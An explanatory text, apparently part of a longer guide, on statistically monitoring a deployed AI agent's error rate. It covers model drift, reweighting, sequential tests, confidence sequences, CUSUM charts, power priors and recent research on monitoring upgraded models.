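An error rate measured on last month's decisions describes the agent and its cases as they were that month. Six errors in 234 decisions would be equally good evidence a year later if nothing relevant had changed. But agents and their work change often, sometimes without any announcement.

### Changes that void an interval

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists what can change after release, including the requests, users, retrieved documents, tools and the model itself. The table shows what such changes mean for an agent that issues refunds.

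| Change | Example | What the old sample can still show |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model behind the agent | How the old version behaved |
| Changed prompt or tool | The refund tool gains an option for partial refunds | How the agent behaved before the change |
| New mix of known cases | Foreign orders rise from 10% to 30% of the total | The new error rate, after reweighting |
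| New kind of case | The company starts selling subscriptions | Nothing about subscriptions |
| Users who adapt | Customers learn which wording gets a refund approved | Little, because cases that look the same have become harder |

A company may not know when a provider has altered the model its agent uses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Two providers replied to their questions but would not give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The test costs about 14 cents a year per service, but fewer than a quarter of the services they tried return these probabilities. It also can't show whether a change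 affected the error rate, so a team can best use it to decide when to start a new sample.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a company suspend the agent as soon as its model version changes, discard the monitoring baseline, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. This prevents a team from relying on evidence about a model it no longer uses, but people have to handle every case while the agent is suspended.

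### What reweighting can repair

If only the mix of cases has changed, the team can correct the old estimate without new labels. Suppose the old sample contained 900 domestic orders with 9 errors (1%) and 100 foreign orders with 11 errors (11%), for an overall error rate of 2%. If kind *k* now makes up a share *w*ₖ of the work, and the old sample had an error rate *p̂*ₖ in *n*ₖ decisions of that kind, the new rate and its standard error are

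$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

With 30% foreign orders, the new rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%. The error rate has doubled, although the agent behaves as before on each kind of order. The standard error is 0.97 percentage points, so the 1,000 old decisions estimate the new rate about as precisely as 410 fresh ones would. Much of the new estimate depends on the 100 foreign orders.

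Reweighting fails if the agent's behaviour on the same cases has changed. If a new model version gets 20% of foreign orders wrong, the true rate is 6.7%, but the formula still gives 4%. Reweighting also fails if customers adapt, because the orders labelled "foreign" then include harder cases than they used to.

After a model update, the team can still use old cases if the log contains the correct action for each. It can run the new version on the same 1,000 cases, compare its actions with the recorded answers, and reweight the results to match the current mix of cases. For long tasks, this requires a realistic copy of the systems the agent works with.

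### Looking every week

A team that monitors an agent usually recomputes the interval as new decisions arrive. If it does so every week and stops as soon as an ordinary 95% interval excludes the rate it is testing against, each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to produce a false result. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the chance of at least one false result when the true rate equals the tested rate.

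| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 22.6% chance of producing at least one false result, but successive looks share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly. These figures include errors in both directions. A team that stops early only when the result favors the agent would wrongly declare it safe about 7% of the time after five looks, compared with 2.5% after one. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that a false result eventually becomes certain if there is no limit on the number of looks.

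In simulations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 agent runs. The intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations.

If the team plans its looks in advance, it can use a stricter threshold at each one. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, from the James Lind Library, reports that ten looks raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses a very strict threshold at early looks and an almost normal one at the last, so it needs few extra observations. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that, in a design with one interim look, the method increased the maximum sample by between 0.4% and 3.8%, depending on the reasons for which the test could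 stop early. A related method, alpha spending, lets the team change the number and timing of looks, but the results so far must not influence when it looks.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test during the Second World War that lets the tester check the results after every observation. The tester chooses two error rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and after each decision compares how likely the data so far would be under each rate.

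Suppose an agent should pass if it errs on 2% of decisions and fail if it errs on 5%. The score starts at zero and changes with each decision:

$$\text{right: } +\ln\frac{0.98}{0.95} = +0.031, \qquad \text{wrong: } +\ln\frac{0.02}{0.05} = -0.916$$

For a 5% chance of passing the bad agent and a 20% chance of failing the good one, an agent passes when its score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and fails when it drops to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. An agent that makes no errors passes after 90 decisions, and each error adds about 30 decisions. An agent that makes three errors in the first 41 decisions fails.

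The fixed test with the same two error chances takes 234 decisions. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes an average of about 160 for the good agent and 80 for the bad one. The true averages are somewhat higher because a single error can move the score well past the lower limit. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, from the US Census Bureau, notes that the test also meets its error targets only approximately.

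Wald's test always ends eventually, but nobody can say in advance when. For an agent with a true error rate of about 3.3%, a few tests in a hundred would take more than 500 decisions. Medical trials rarely use the test. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because it can continue forever if the true value lies between the two chosen values, which overstates the problem.

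### Intervals that hold at every look

Wald's test gives a verdict but no estimate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each decision, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate. The team can look as often as it likes, stop for any reason and report the latest interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several formulas. For right-or-wrong decisions, one of them puts the limits at the observed rate plus or minus

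$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\left(\frac n4+\rho\right)\ln\frac{n/4+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}}$$

where *α* is 0.05 and *ρ* is a constant that the team fixes in advance. A value of 16 makes the interval relatively narrowest at around 500 decisions. The *n*/4 comes from the largest possible variance of a single score, so the formula gives the same margin for an error rate of 1% as for one of 50%.

An older sequence, due to the statistician Herbert Robbins, suits low error rates better. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) gives its general form. If every rate has equal weight at the start, then after *x* errors in *n* decisions the interval contains every rate *p* for which

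$$\frac{n!}{x!\,(n-x)!}\,p^x(1-p)^{n-x} \;\ge\; \frac{0.05}{n+1}$$

The method works like a bet against each candidate rate. The gambler starts with one dollar, and after *n* decisions has 1/(*n* + 1) divided by the left-hand side. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most one in 20. The method therefore rejects a rate once the gambler betting against it has more than 20 dollars.

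| Sample | Formula | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors in 100 | Howard | ±9.8 points | ±16.9 points | 1.7 |
| 500 errors in 1,000 | Howard | ±3.1 points | ±4.8 points | 1.6 |
| 10 errors in 100 | Robbins | 5.5% to 17.4% | 2.9% to 22.8% | 1.7 |
| 100 errors in 1,000 | Robbins | 8.3% to 12.0% | 6.9% to 13.8% | 1.9 |

These ratios are consistent with Howard and colleagues' statement that the flexibility less than doubles the interval's width. Matching the ordinary interval's width requires a larger increase in the number of decisions. At an error rate of 10%, Robbins's sequence needs roughly three to four times as many. A team that will look only three or four times should therefore plan those looks and use a stricter level at each.

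A confidence sequence accounts for repeated checks of the data, but not for a change in the agent. If the error rate rises in week ten, the estimate still averages in the nine earlier weeks, so it understates the current rate.

### How long it takes to notice a change

To find out whether the error rate has risen, a team can compare the decisions before a certain date with those after it. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a 5% chance of a false result and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of checked decisions in each period is

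$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The table applies this to an agent with an error rate of 2% and a team that checks 200 decisions a week.

| The error rate rises from 2% to | Decisions in each period | Weeks in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 19 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 6 |
| 6% | 370 | 2 |
| 8% | 200 | 1 |

If the error rate doubles to 4%, the team needs nearly six weeks of data collected after the change. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month would make about 550 errors in that time, half of them because of the change.

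Part of this requirement comes from uncertainty about the old rate. If a long record has established that rate at 2%, about 480 new decisions, or two and a half weeks of data, are enough to detect a rise to 4%. But the team still has to decide which date to test.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids choosing a date. Hospitals use it to monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. The chart uses the same kind of score as Wald's test, but it never goes below zero:

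$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1}+W_i)$$

For detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, *W*ᵢ is ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693 for an error and ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021 for a right decision, so one error cancels about 34 right decisions. The floor at zero prevents a long good record from hiding a recent problem.

The level that triggers an alarm determines how often false alarms occur and how long it takes to detect a real change. At a level of 4, a false alarm occurs on average about once in 11,000 decisions, or roughly once a year for this team. The alarm comes after an average of about 410 decisions, or two weeks, if the error rate doubles, and after a little over 100 decisions if it jumps to 8%.

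The chart depends on an accurate baseline. If the agent's normal error rate is 2.5% instead of the assumed 2%, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 2,700 decisions, or every 13 weeks. A rough estimate can't distinguish these two rates. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used four years of hospital records to set the baseline for a chart of newborns in poor condition, then monitored the fifth year. Few agents keep the same model for four years.

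### How much old data to keep after an update

A new version of an agent often resembles the old one, so discarding the whole record can waste evidence. A power prior is a Bayesian method for keeping part of it. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For error counts this has a simple effect: every old decision counts as a fraction *a* of a new one. With *x*₀ errors in *n*₀ old decisions and *x* errors in *n* new ones, the estimate is about

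$$\hat p = \frac{x+a\,x_0}{n+a\,n_0}$$

Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 checked decisions, and the new one made 6 in its first 200. The intervals below are Wilson intervals for the combined counts.

| Old data kept | Counts used | Estimate | 95% interval | Average estimate if the new version's true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 4.0% |
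| One fifth | 10 of 400 | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.5% | 3.0% |
| All | 26 of 1,200 | 2.2% | 1.5% to 3.2% | 2.3% |

Keeping all the evidence from before the update gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes an error rate of 4%, even though six errors in 200 decisions would not be unusual at that rate. Discarding the old evidence avoids this bias, but the team has to escalate cases for longer while it collects new evidence, which is unnecessary if the update changed nothing. Keeping a fifth of it reduces both risks, but if the new version errs on 4% of decisions, the estimate is still one percentage point too low on average.

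The old data don't show which fraction is right. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) describes the common practice of fixing *a* and checking how the results change for other values, including 0 and 1. In the example, a team that tolerates an error rate of 4% would approve the agent only if the team kept all the old data, so the approval would depend on an assumption about the update.

Letting the data choose the fraction works poorly. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that as data accumulate, the learned fraction falls to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't reach one even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds approximately the same limit on borrowing from old data when the data are success counts.

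When deciding whether to let an agent act alone after a new model version, the safer default is to count none of the old data. The old version usually had a good record, or the team would not have deployed it, so old data tend to make the new version look better than it is. Counting a larger fraction of the old data is easier to defend after a small change to a tool that the agent doesn't use for the decisions in question.

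### Monitoring deployed models with guarantees

Researchers have recently tried to develop guarantees that hold however often the error rate is checked, even when labels are scarce and models change. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use prediction-powered inference for this. At each time step, their monitor receives one human label and 15 machine labels. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the tolerated level.

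One test of the monitor used a small language model that answered questions, which became harder from step 200. The model's true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. The machine labels therefore helped, but the alarm still came 250 to 300 human labels after the questions became harder, even though the default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. One reason for the delay is that the monitor averages errors over the whole deployment, so the lower error rate in the first 200 steps keeps the average down.

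*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) studies a repeatedly upgraded service that returns a set of possible answers to each question. A miss occurs when the set omits the right answer. After each upgrade, the operator draws fresh labelled questions, sets a new threshold and computes an upper limit on the miss rate. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 independent limits is wrong is 99.4%. The method therefore caps the overall chance of a wrong limit and divides that allowance among all attempted upgrades, including those the operator discards.

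A gambler's wealth, as in Robbins's sequence, then measures the accumulated evidence that misses exceed the current limit. This wealth carries over from one version to the next. In replays of recorded model scores, with the total probability of a false alarm capped at 5%, the alarm fired within 5,000 questions on all 210 sequences with a harmful change and on none of the 222 without one.

A threshold set for one model can become unreliable when that model is replaced. In one test with a target miss rate of 10%, a weaker model replaced the original. A threshold based on the old model's scores let the miss rate rise to 16.4%, while one based on fresh questions kept it at 9.9%. But with 100 fresh questions, the monitor enforced an upper limit of 17.5%, so even a miss rate of 16.4% would not count as a breach. Enforcing a stricter limit requires more labels after every upgrade.

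Other recent papers address narrower parts of the problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses other models' past answers to choose test questions, so that a confidence sequence for a new model narrows faster. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms within a single run to catch a failing agent before the outcome is known. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies risk decisions whose correct answers arrive late. It recommends methods that remain valid at any time, but its evaluation used simple thresholds.
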